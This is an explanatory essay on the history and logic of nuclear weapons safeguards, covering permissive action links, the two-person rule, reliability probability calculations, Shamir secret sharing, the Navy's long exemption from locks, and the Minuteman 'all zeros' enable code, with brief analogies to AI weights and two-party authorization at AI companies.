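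Wiesner's fallback for an emergency was to release the numbers to the American custodians. This would restore the old state of readiness, but also the old weaknesses. The custodians would still know the numbers after the crisis, so the government would have to relock the weapons and change the codes to take back control.

Personnel appear to change PAL codes periodically, even without an emergency. They now use the Code Management System, a set of software and equipment that came into full operation in November 2001 and served all PALs by the spring of 2004. If an air base is in danger of capture, the stored codes are among the first things its personnel must destroy.

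### The one path every use must take

Bellovin, a computer-security researcher, concluded from PALs that anyone who wants to control access to something should "find the One True Mandatory Path" to its use and block it.

A nuclear weapon suits this approach because it will not produce its designed explosion unless electrical energy reaches its detonators in the right way. The designers know the energy's path in advance and have some choice about where to block it. Some early bombs had dozens of detonators, so locking each wire would have required dozens of switches. Agnew's receiver acted earlier in the sequence, on the arming circuits, where far fewer switches were needed.

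A lock that blocks only one path is also easier to check. Bellovin compares the protected part of the weapon to a trusted computing base, the part of a computer system on which all its security depends. Engineers can study a small, self-contained part thoroughly without trusting everything connected to it. He adds that the secret needed to arm the weapon should not be inside that part, since an attacker could then learn it by taking the lock apart.

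The approach fails if there is a way to use the weapon that avoids the lock. A lock on a missile's launch equipment blocks every launch from that equipment but not every use of the warhead, so it matters exactly what the designer is trying to prevent. The lesson is harder to apply to something people can copy, such as an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a copy can provide a way around the lock.

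### What Bellovin inferred

Declassified papers and official manuals describe coded switches inside weapons, arming circuits that stay open without the code, and devices that disable a weapon after tampering. How the newer locks perform these functions is classified.

Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, wrote in the abstract of his 2004 conference talk, *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, that he would "speculate" about how the locks work. He considered several possibilities, including switches that interrupt the high-voltage supply and a code that decrypts data the weapon needs. He thought the older locks probably used rotating switches similar to those in wartime cipher machines. Agnew's memorandum, which he obtained later, supports the general idea of an interrupted circuit, though it places the interruption earlier than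 he had guessed. It doesn't show how microprocessor-based locks work several decades later. Bellovin ended his talk by admitting that he still knew nothing definite about the mechanism.

His judgement that nobody can bypass a Category F lock needs similar caution. He wrote only that bypassing one "does not appear to be possible", and the evidence needed to test this is secret. Official definitions of use control set a lower standard, because they include delaying unauthorised use as well as preventing it.

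The supposed connection with public-key cryptography is the least certain part of the story. In public-key cryptography, each user has two related keys and can publish one while keeping the other private. This makes possible digital signatures that only the holder of the private key can create but anyone with the public key can check. At a retirement event for Gus Simmons, who had led much of Sandia's work on attacking its own locks, a retired NSA chief cryptographer named Jim Frazer said that Kennedy's order had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Simmons agreed, although five minutes earlier he had said that he learned of the idea from a column in *Scientific American*.

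Another researcher, Matt Blaze, then asked the Kennedy Library for the order and the memorandum behind it. Neither mentioned public-key cryptography. Bellovin wondered whether Wiesner's concern about the forces holding the weapons had led the NSA to look for a way to prove who had sent an arming code, and so to invent digital signatures. This would fit the better-documented British claim to have invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, because the British did not invent signatures.

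It is doubtful that the locks themselves used public-key cryptography, because their codes of six or twelve digits are much too short for any known public-key system. Signing launch orders would also be difficult, because the radio link to submerged submarines carries about one bit a minute, so a 1,024-bit signature would take about 17 hours to arrive. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it.

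## How the two-person rule works, and the arithmetic behind it

A coded lock stops people who lack the code. It is less effective against people whose jobs give them access to weapons, codes or launch equipment, so for them the United States relies on the presence of a colleague. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires both people to understand the safety and security requirements and to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. An older civilian version, the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, also requires each person to be in a position to detect such a procedure, so both must watch the work as well as understand it.

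### No-lone zones

The U.S. Air Force calls the rule the "two-person concept" and enforces it in "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Signs mark these zones at entrances inside a facility but never on the outside, presumably to avoid showing an intruder which buildings matter.

Each member of a team must be certified as personally reliable, have completed nuclear safety training, know the requirements of the task, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and be assigned to the task. A specialist who does not meet these conditions may enter only with two people who do. The guard at the entrance cannot act as the second person for someone inside.

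A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if no tampering takes place. It is not a violation if team members briefly lose sight of each other without giving anyone that opportunity. The Air Force gives the example of a team member who goes into a lavatory inside the zone, which is acceptable if the lavatory gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is.

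The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set the goal of ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. The 2020 instruction changed the goal to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. The newer wording is more realistic, since the second person may notice too late or fail to react.

One exception to the two-person rule uses a second lock in place of the second person. When a maintenance team has removed all the critical components from a launch centre, one qualified person may watch the service-lift door alone if two combination locks secure it and nobody knows both combinations. In one version, the watcher knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door and confirms the number with someone off site, and nobody may keep spare seals on site.

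In an emergency, commanders may depart from the safety rules, including the two-person rule, but an exercise does not count as an emergency. Even in an emergency, nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

### Inside a Minuteman launch centre

For a Minuteman missile crew, a launch would begin with an alarm and a coded message over a loudspeaker. Two people must each decode and authenticate the order, according to Scientific American's *No One Should Have Sole Authority to Launch a Nuclear Attack*. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid the crew to send a command that enables or launches a missile until both officers have authenticated the order. The two must also agree that the order is authentic before they insert their keys, according to a National Park Service history. Working separately and then comparing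 results protects against honest mistakes, such as a misread character, and against an officer who falsely claims that the codes match.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the next steps at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that is now part of a historic site. The officers took two launch keys from a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel and strapped themselves into their chairs. The commander called out the code one character at a time, and the deputy checked and repeated each one. Then they turned their keys together. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

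Newer consoles achieve the same thing differently. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that a key and three "cooperative launch switches" must all turn at the same moment, which one person doesn't have enough hands to do.

A successful key turn sends a "launch vote", which can go to any number of missiles in the crew's squadron, according to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. A launch needs a second vote, which comes from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

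Other crews can also cancel a launch command. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor every missile in the squadron and inhibit its launch, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must start to inhibit it immediately. If only one vote arrives, a timer runs for at least 30 minutes to give the monitoring centres time to notice and respond. The timer suggests that a single vote can still take effect, perhaps because planners wanted one surviving crew to be able to carry out an order after an attack. However, a crew that tried to launch on its own while other centres were working would face several other crews able and required to stop it.

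A centre that can inhibit a launch could also block a genuine order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never problem. Wiese reports that several centres acting together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch.

If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew must normally clear the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code for inhibiting. At higher states of alert, commanders can send operational launch panels to the centre, but the Air Force still requires two complete crews on duty, even in the same room, and both must authenticate an order.

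One officer at a time may sleep during a shift. Both must stay awake and able to detect an unauthorized act if the container holding the authentication cards is unlocked, if someone may have compromised a code, if the blast door is not secure, or if a seal on critical equipment is in doubt. They must also stay awake when an outsider is in the room, unless the outsider is one of certain senior commanders and neither knows the current unlock codes nor has had access to the Air Force's studies of unauthorized launch.

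Other rules divide knowledge in a similar way. No individual or courier team may hold a combination of codes and devices that reveals everything needed to enable or launch a weapon. Anyone who has seen the current code values needs an escort to enter a launch centre or silo that contains operational codes. Teams of two inspect the seals on the launch equipment at every change of crew, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed.

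### The submarine version

On a missile submarine, the authentication value in the emergency action message must match, bit for bit, a sealed authenticator that the crew keeps under two-person control. According to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, before October 1997 the captain also considered whether the message had exactly the right format, whether all its parts decoded properly, and whether it made sense in the circumstances. If it passed, he told the crew over the loudspeakers to prepare for a strategic launch. Since October 1997, the crew has also needed an unlocking code from outside the submarine.

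According to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), the crew then brings the submarine to a depth of about 150 feet and prepares the missiles' guidance gyroscopes. The missiles leave their tubes at 15-second intervals, beginning roughly 15 minutes after the president's order. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) reports on a shortened drill aboard the USS *Pennsylvania*, which could carry up to 24 missiles. At Blair's rate, firing all 24 would take just under six minutes.

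A submarine on patrol has no neighbouring crew that can cast a second vote or inhibit the launch, so much depends on how many people on board must take part and on the code that comes from outside. But a submarine is hard to find, so its crew has time to question an order. Blair writes that if an order came without any earlier increase in alert, the submarines would surface to confirm that it was valid.

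### What a matching code proves

The two-person rule checks that a launch order is authentic. It does not check that the order is wise.

Blair explains that when the codes match, crews assume the order came from the president. But the Pentagon's command centre and its alternates hold all the codes in the message, so a match proves only that the sender had the right codes. The crew must trust that the officers at the command centre identified the president correctly and sent what he ordered.

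The crew cannot tell from the message whether an enemy attack is real or whether the president has good reasons. A second officer does not help, because both officers have the same message and no other evidence. They also have little time for discussion. Blair estimated that a Minuteman crew could complete its launch checklist in slightly more than a minute. The submarine captain's old test of whether a message made sense left some room for judgement, but only about whether the message was plausible.

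Blair defines the two-person rule as a ban on access or control by any single person "other than the president". Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, which the procedure was never meant to establish.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

A second person offers little protection if both are unreliable. The Pentagon therefore screens and monitors people through the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, formerly the Personnel Reliability Program. The program covers everyone who handles, controls or has access to nuclear weapons, everyone who controls others' access, and everyone with access to the sealed authenticators that crews use to check orders.

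According to *Scientific American*, the program assesses mental fitness, financial history, and physical and emotional well-being, among other things. Financial history probably matters because a person in debt is easier to bribe or blackmail. The magazine's editors also point out that no comparable evaluation applies to the president.

Wiese explains that the program removes both people who would be more likely to launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. "Reliable" therefore means willing to carry out any authentic order and no other. An officer who wanted to judge for himself whether an order was wise would be unreliable by this standard. In this respect the program makes the system less able to check the president, because it removes some of the people most likely to refuse him.

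Scott Johnston, who managed the program at one missile wing, conceded that people who pass are open to the same temptations as everyone else. The Air Force also restricts people who have only interim certification. Two of them may not form a team, and none may pilot a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, where no colleague could watch them.

Air Force doctrine groups coded locks, the reliability program and the two-person concept as "positive measures". The Department of Defense acknowledges that such measures do not give absolute assurance, and it layers them to reduce the number of single points of failure.

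### How much a second person helps

Simple probability shows how much a second layer can add. The figures here are assumptions, not measurements of real officers.

Suppose that each officer, given the opportunity, would act without authority with probability 0.001, or one in a thousand. If the two officers are independent, so that one officer's misconduct does not make the other's more likely, the probability that both would do it is

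0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Requiring a second person has made misuse a thousand times less likely.

Real pairs are not fully independent. Two officers might believe the same false story, give in to the same threat, or share a grievance, or one might talk the other into it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event or influence that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose that 5 percent of each officer's risk comes from causes that affect both of them. The probability of misuse is then the shared risk plus the chance that both act for separate reasons:

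(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000509

That is about 51 in a million. A small departure from independence raises the pair's risk about fiftyfold, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared causes. If only 1 percent of the risk were shared, the figure would still be about 11 in a million.

Adding a third officer whose agreement is also required would only reduce the risk from 51 to 50 in a million, if the shared causes affected all three. Halving the risk from shared causes would bring the total down to about 26 in a million. Drawing the two people from different units, or giving them separate channels for checking an order, could therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third person from the same room. The same reasoning applies to two-party authorization in AI companies, where an employee's sensitive request takes effect only after a second employee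 approves it.

Requiring a second person also makes the system less available. If each officer is fit and present with probability 0.98, both are available with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. The chance of being unable to act almost doubles, from 2 percent to about 4 percent.

One remedy is to authorize three people and require any two of them. This group can act if all three are available, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

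0.98³ + (3 × 0.98² × 0.02) = 0.9412 + 0.0576 = 0.9988

The group is available 99.9 percent of the time, more often than one person alone. But three people form three possible pairs, any of which could misuse the system, so the risk is about three in a million if the people are independent of one another. The table compares the arrangements.

| People required | Available | Misuse per million, if independent | Misuse per million, with 5% common-cause risk |
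|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 98.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 of 2 | 96.0% | 1 | 51 |
| 2 of 3 | 99.9% | 3 | 53 |
| 3 of 3 | 94.1% | 0.001 | 50 |

Once common causes are included, a third key-holder adds very little to the risk of misuse and still greatly improves availability. But the availability column also assumes that key-holders become unavailable independently, and one bomb could incapacitate a whole group if its members were in the same place.

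A Minuteman squadron, in which any two of the five crews can launch, uses this idea with crews instead of individuals. If each crew is available 96.04 percent of the time, the chance that fewer than two of the five are available is about 12 in a million. The squadron more than recovers the availability it loses by requiring two officers in each centre. The calculation for misuse is less trustworthy because it assumes that the crews act independently. If each crew had a one-in-a-million chance of trying to launch, independently of the others, the chance that at least two would do so is about one in 100 billion. That number would be meaningless if a forged order with the right codes deceived all five crews at once.

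### Threshold schemes

The lift door with two combination locks is a two-of-two arrangement, so if one of the combinations is lost, nobody can open the door. In a threshold scheme, which is more general, any k of n key-holders can act together, but fewer than k cannot. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this for a secret number, such as the key to a lock or an encrypted file.

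For a threshold of two, Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each key-holder receives one point on the line.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Suppose the secret is 7. The person who sets up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 5, which gives the line

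f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 11)

The key-holders receive these shares:

- At x = 1, 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1.
- At x = 2, 7 + 10 = 17, which leaves 6.
- At x = 3, 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 0.

Any two of these people can recover the secret. The holders at x = 1 and x = 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 6 − 1 = 5. They then go back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The holders at x = 2 and x = 3 get a slope of 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11. Going back two steps from 6 gives 6 − 10 = −4, or 7. For the holders at x = 1 and x = 3, the shares change by −1, or 10 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is 5 and the secret is again 1 − 5 = −4, or 7.

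Someone with only one share learns nothing about the secret. The person with the share 1 at x = 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 1 modulo 11. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 5, 0 with a slope of 1, or 3 with a slope of 9. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

Cutting a code in half gives weaker protection, because someone who knows three digits of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities to try instead of a million. In practice, Shamir's method uses a very large prime number in place of 11, which makes guessing impractical. For a threshold of three, it replaces the line with a parabola, which three points determine.

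Key-holders need not have equal power. Shamir gave the example of a company that requires three shares to sign a cheque. Each executive holds one share, each vice-president holds two, and the president holds three, so the president can sign alone. A threshold scheme can therefore allow or prevent sole authority, depending on how many shares each person receives.

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia developed schemes for groups whose members are not interchangeable. In a compartmented scheme, for example, two rival countries could require two officials from each side to approve an action, so four officials from one country could not authorize it alone. Simmons also studied schemes in which people hold their shares in advance but cannot use them until they receive another number. Similarly, Bellovin suggests that a launch message could carry the key to codes already stored at a base.

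The published Air Force rules describe split codes and split combinations rather than Shamir's method. A threshold scheme like Shamir's also lacks some of the protections of the two-person rule. It checks only the number of shares, so one person who steals a second share can meet a two-share threshold. It does not require the holders to watch each other work. Once they combine their shares, the whole secret exists in one place, where someone could copy it and use it again, whereas two officers who have turned their keys together still need each other the next time.

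### When more people make a system less safe

All these calculations treat a person's reliability as independent of who else is present. Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford, challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. American officials had hurried to put more guards at nuclear facilities after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

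Adding people does little good if they share the same weakness, a problem called common-cause failure or common-mode error. Each new person with access is another possible wrongdoer. If any two of ten people can open something, there are 45 possible pairs, compared with one when only two people have access.

Shirking means that people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the work. Suppose that one careful inspector catches 95 percent of wrong acts and misses 5 percent. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would miss only 0.25 percent. But if both relax and each catches just 70 percent, together they miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than one careful inspector. The pair does better than the single inspector only if each still catches at least about 78 percent.

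Under the two-person rule, shirking is a danger mainly in work that depends on watching. It is less of a problem for a key turn, because the equipment will not respond unless both officers act. But an officer can turn a key without properly checking the message, which may be why the Air Force requires both officers to authenticate it.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because a safeguard seems to allow it. It can be deliberate, as a 1977 change to the Minuteman missile system shows. According to Blair (2015), the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, wanted fewer crews and decided to let officers nap on duty to ease their heavier schedule. To make up for the weaker human check, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres, so that the code would arrive only with a launch order. Safety probably improved overall, because crews had already been sleeping against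 the rules while holding everything they needed to enable their missiles. A new safeguard can therefore justify relaxing an old one if someone has worked out what each one prevents.

In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added other ways a larger guard force could do harm, such as weakening the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He noted that, as Sagan acknowledged, these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Adding guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism can make a system backfire, but not how often this happens at real sites.

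The Pentagon's safety rules already include the kind of limit that Sagan's argument suggests. Any operation with a nuclear weapon requires at least two people, but commanders must also keep the total number to the minimum that the work allows.

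## Why the armed services resisted, and why the Navy stayed exempt

Almost all American military leaders opposed coded locks at first, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Norstad at NATO and General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). According to Bellovin, officers feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable, and they resented the notion that the American military couldn't be trusted.

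### The case against the locks

A missing code is a much worse problem than a jammed lock because it can disable the whole force at once. Suppose a force has 1,000 weapons and one lock in a hundred jams. About ten weapons would fail, and planners could compensate by aiming spare weapons at the most important targets. If every weapon instead depends on one message that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of not arriving, the average loss is still ten weapons, but in any actual war the force would lose either none or all 1,000.

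An enemy could also make a missing code more likely by attacking the headquarters and radio stations that would send it. If he expected a few well-placed strikes to leave the arsenal locked, he would have more reason to strike first, which is the danger Feaver described to the Senate. Wiesner's fallback, releasing the codes to lower commanders, works in a crisis that builds over days, but after a surprise attack there might be nobody left to release them.

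SAC had particular reason to worry about delay. The Soviet Union could target its fixed missile silos, so crews might have to launch within minutes or lose the missiles.

The Joint Chiefs shared the Joint Committee's narrower objection to locking weapons under sole American control. If the danger was a foreign pilot or coup, locking an American unit's weapon would add a risk of failure without reducing that danger.

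The complaint about trust had a history. The Department of Defense's account of the 1946 debate over who should control atomic energy quotes a writer who recalled that some people saw civilian control as a way to prevent "brass hat" abuse. The services did not get full custody of the weapons at their own storage sites until 1959. Two or three years later, civilians proposed a device that would prevent officers from using the weapons they held.

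The distrust that officers sensed was real. In the U.S. State Department's *Atomic stockpiles memorandum*, officials discussed an electronic "interlock" that someone, possibly the president, could release remotely, and regretted that the technology was still some years away. They also worried that the Joint Chiefs badly overestimated their own authority.

This may be why the name changed. "Interlock" and "Prohibited Action Link" describe a device that stops people, while "Permissive" describes the same switch as someone with the code would see it. Officials used several names in 1961 and 1962, so it is unclear which came first. A friendlier name might have eased some resentment, but it did not affect reliability.

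### Locks in exchange for forward deployment

According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept locks because the locks let them put nuclear weapons near the front lines with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Without locks, a commander had to choose between keeping short-range weapons too far back to fire in time and keeping them where an advancing army might overrun them. Feaver told the senators that in the later Cold War, weapons in remote places near potential battlefields had PALs.

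Locks also made it easier to place weapons with allies who distrusted one another. Admiral Holland, a former director of theater and strategic nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, recalls in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* that locks addressed Turkish worries about American weapons on Greek aircraft. He describes an American captain standing beside the runway with the code written on a large blackboard for the pilot to read. Holland dates this to the 1950s, before the locks existed, so he may not remember the details exactly.

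The generals changed their minds partly under pressure. Kennedy had halted the dispersal of weapons to allies until plans for locks were under way, so a commander who wanted more warheads had a reason to accept locks whatever he thought of them. In March 1963 the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of competing work. Even so, it probably ran late. The AEC had expected to finish by August 1964, but in July of that year the deputy secretary of defense sent Bundy a modified schedule that also listed requirements for 1965 and 1966 (U.S. Department of Defense, 1964).

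The benefit was also smaller at first than the generals may have believed, because the early locks could not fully protect a captured weapon and Wiesner had no lock for the Davy Crockett. The bargain improved for commanders as later locks became able to disable the weapon.

SAC had no comparable reason to accept locks on the Minuteman missile, which would stay in its silos in the United States with or without them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memorandum of 10 August, postponed the decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles eventually got a launch-enable system, but SAC reportedly complied only nominally, by setting the code to zeros.

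Holland, by contrast, understood some years later that the Air Force had decided on the Minuteman locks on its own initiative. It had cut the crew of a launch centre from four men, as on the older Titan missile, to two, and wanted an outside code to compensate. This reasoning is plausible and may well have persuaded some Air Force planners. But the 1963 memorandum shows that the Defense Department was also considering the decision, and a command that wanted the protection of a code would hardly have set it to zeros.

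### The Navy's argument

Although Kennedy's order covered some of the Navy's carrier weapons, its missile submarines went without a coded lock for another 35 years.

The original reasons for locks did not apply to submarines. Their crews were all American, with no foreign sentries or pilots, and an enemy would have to find a submarine before capturing it. Even the Joint Committee had objected to locks on American ships.

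Another argument for the Navy's exemption was that a code sent from outside would be one more thing that might not reach a submarine. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so a submerged submarine can receive only short, slow messages, and an enemy might destroy the transmitters on shore.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a crew already needed an authenticated order from outside. If no message got through, the crew was not supposed to launch, whether or not the weapons were locked. A code creates a new risk only if it lengthens the message, travels separately or arrives garbled. The Navy's defenders also considered the radio link highly reliable. Another article from the Naval Submarine League describes contact with submarines on alert as "virtually unbroken" over two decades, and adds that an agency outside the Navy evaluates communications on every patrol. If the link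 was that reliable, the code would nearly always arrive too. The lock would make a large difference only if someone wanted the captain to be able to fire without a new order, as under predelegation.

The Navy relied most on the size of the crew. Captain Mel Lyman, a retired submariner writing for the Naval Submarine League, recalls that the submarine force argued successfully for years that a launch was so complex and needed so many people that a PAL would be redundant. Before preparing to fire, the missile crew had to hear the captain's announcement over the loudspeakers and a similar one from the executive officer on a separate telephone system. Exercises used different words, so nobody could mistake a real launch for a drill.

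But most of the crew needed for a launch never saw the order, so they could not check it themselves. They heard two officers announce that it had come, and trained to act on that announcement. If twenty people each verified the order independently, the chance that all twenty would go along with a false one would be tiny. If eighteen of them relied on the other two, it would be close to the chance that those two were mistaken or dishonest. This is the common-cause problem again, with the announcement as the shared cause. The large crew did offer protection against a captain who acted openly without an order, since any of several people could refuse to help him.

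### The dispute of the 1980s

Holland writes that the issue arose only in the late 1970s, when supporters of land-based missiles raised it, and that academics took it up later. Harvard's Kennedy School of Government held a conference on the subject in February 1986. Feaver and Peter Stein then edited *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), a book on the evolution of PALs.

Around the same time, a letter signed "Jerry Miller", probably Vice Admiral G. E. Miller, appeared in The Submarine Review's *Discussions*. He wrote that the critics disliked military personnel on board having direct control over the launch of Trident missiles. According to him, they wanted a PAL on every naval missile, with civilians controlling the codes, and they imagined a captain destroying the world alone or with his crew's help. Miller thought they did not understand "special trust and confidence", a phrase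 from the commission that every American officer receives. He saw the commission itself as a safeguard and believed that installing a lock would mean treating it as worthless.

The critics could support a lock without thinking that captains were untrustworthy. Before 1997 a submarine carried everything its crew needed for a launch, so the people on board were the only safeguard against an unauthorized one. A lock would almost never matter if those people were as reliable as Miller believed, but it would matter enormously if he was wrong about one crew in several decades. Miller replied that a lock that made Trident considerably less reliable would weaken deterrence on every day of those decades to guard against something that might never happen.

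He made the Navy's argument that PALs could make Trident less reliable, but he did not claim to know by how much. He wrote that their effect on Trident "could stand some good analysis", and suggested that some young naval officers build a model of it.

Rivalry between the services also made the Navy suspicious. In 1961 Miller took part in a war game at SAC headquarters on whether the Navy's Polaris submarines could survive an attack. He remembered Polaris as a threat to the bomber and the land-based missile, and so to the budgets of the services that owned them. The demand for PALs looked to him like another attack on a successful naval weapon. He also admitted that the Navy's own future role was at stake.

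In July 1988 Miller set out his views at length in "Who Needs PALs?", an article in the naval journal *Proceedings*. Feaver, Stein and others replied, and the exchange became bitter. Eugene Carroll, a retired rear admiral at the Center for Defense Information, protested in the journal's *Comment and Discussion* (1988) that Miller had cited a claim that the FBI had linked the centre to Soviet disinformation. Carroll said the FBI had reported nothing of the kind. Holland also believed that the critics' "real aim is nuclear disarmament". He objected, too, that extra locks played down the selection, training and procedures on which safety at sea depended. This was a better point, because a service that trusts its hardware may well put less effort into its people.

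### The Kirkpatrick review

The decision finally came from outside the Navy. After separate initiatives by Senator Sam Nunn and President George H. W. Bush, Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney set up a committee to review the safeguards on American nuclear weapons. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it, and R. L. J. Long, a retired admiral, was her deputy. The committee reported in 1992, and large parts of its report remain secret.

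The *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the report's unclassified parts. Cheney asked whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out an authorized order promptly. He also asked whether it was desirable and feasible to put coded control devices on weapons at sea, and to fit all American nuclear weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch. The committee took briefings from experts outside government, used teams that argued against its own ideas, and considered dissenting views.

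The study of destruct devices covered several kinds of missiles and, later, bombs. Such a device could stop a missile launched by mistake, although an enemy who obtained the signal could presumably use it too. The study group identified five options, but NTI found little public information about what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

Lyman writes that, for submarines, the committee recommended locking a critical component of the missile system in a safe on board. The crew would not be able to open the safe until the combination came from outside with a launch order. This is a launch-enable system, not a PAL. Cheney accepted the recommendation, and President Clinton later made it a presidential directive.

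The engineers who designed the lock had to meet conditions that resembled the Navy's old objections. The lock could not delay a launch, lengthen the launch message or reduce the missile's reliability. The crew still had to be able to test the system, fire test missiles and jettison a missile in an emergency. The design also could not affect equipment that the United States shared with Britain, which had bought the same missile.

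They chose the captain's launch key as the component to lock away. It moved from the authentication-code safe, which two people had to open together, to a new safe with two combination locks. Both locks have the same combination and either one opens the safe, so a single jammed lock cannot prevent a launch. A shore team sets the combination in two groups, each of which knows only half. The crew works out the combination from a value in the launch message while other preparations continue. The message already included that value for weapons with PALs, so it did not need to be longer. The Navy fitted the system to every missile submarine in the summer of 1997, by Lyman's account, and put it fully into effect on 1 October. NTI, relying on secondary sources, gives 1996 or 1997.

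Lyman gives two reasons for the Navy's change of position. First, with the Cold War over, the committee had concluded that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. The possibility of a missing code therefore mattered less, and the committee was willing to accept a slightly less ready force if that reduced the risk of nuclear war. Second, the new code gave the captain another proof that an order was genuine. Separate organisations create the unlocking values and the authentication codes and distribute them by separate routes. The two come together only at the highest command posts, so a forger anywhere else would need to obtain both.

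Neither reason concerns rogue crews. Lyman says the committee considered that danger and found the argument as fallacious as it had been during the Cold War. He is a former submariner defending the Navy, and his account is hard to check because the report is secret. Whatever the committee's motives, the safe prevents a crew from launching without the outside code.

If Lyman is right, the Navy changed its position because of pressure from Cheney and Clinton, not because of new evidence about crews. The end of the Cold War had also made the drawbacks of locks less serious, and captains got something useful in return. Much the same had happened in Europe, where Kennedy's order came with the chance to place more weapons farther forward. SAC got no such benefit with its lock, and it reportedly set a code that protected nothing. These are only three cases, but they suggest that orders are better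 at getting locks installed than at getting people to use them properly.

### British submarines

Britain did not fit such locks to its submarines, and in 2007 its defence ministry defended this with an argument the US Navy had made for years. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reports the ministry's view that safeguards like the PAL were "not relevant" to Trident, because a launch needed a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150.

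Rear Admiral John Gower, who had been responsible for nuclear policy at the ministry, gives a different explanation in *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). He writes that British submarines have no PALs, physical or electronic, because of the "last resort" policy. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government and its means of sending orders. Only the prime minister knows what the letter says. It may tell the captain not to fire, but an enemy can't count on that, so even a strike that wiped out London would risk retaliation.

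In all other circumstances the submarine acts on a message from the prime minister, and two people handle the message together at every stage. Two officers on board, neither of them the captain, authenticate it and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. The missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire. A captain who believes that the government has been destroyed must complete a long and complicated procedure before opening the letter. Gower infers that each submarine nevertheless sails with all the information it needs to launch its missiles.

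The ministry's argument about crew size has the same weakness as the American version. The last-resort policy is a stronger reason for having no lock. If London had been destroyed, there might be nobody left to send a code, and without one a captain whose letter told him to retaliate could not do so. The Kirkpatrick committee could recommend an outside code partly because it thought a massive surprise attack had become very unlikely, whereas British prime ministers write their letters in case one happens.

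## How the controls failed in practice

The best-known failure of an American nuclear lock was in the Minuteman missile's launch-enable system, which was meant to stop a crew from launching without a code from outside. According to Bruce Blair, the code was 00000000 for years and every crew knew it.

### The Minuteman enable code

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, February 2004) recounts a conversation Blair had just had with Robert McNamara. McNamara said that, as secretary of defense in the 1960s, he had personally seen to the installation of the Minuteman locks and considered them essential. Blair then told him that SAC had set them all to zeros. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara replied. "Who the hell authorized that?"

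Blair added that the launch checklist required crews to check the locking panel to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero, so the check served to keep the lock open.

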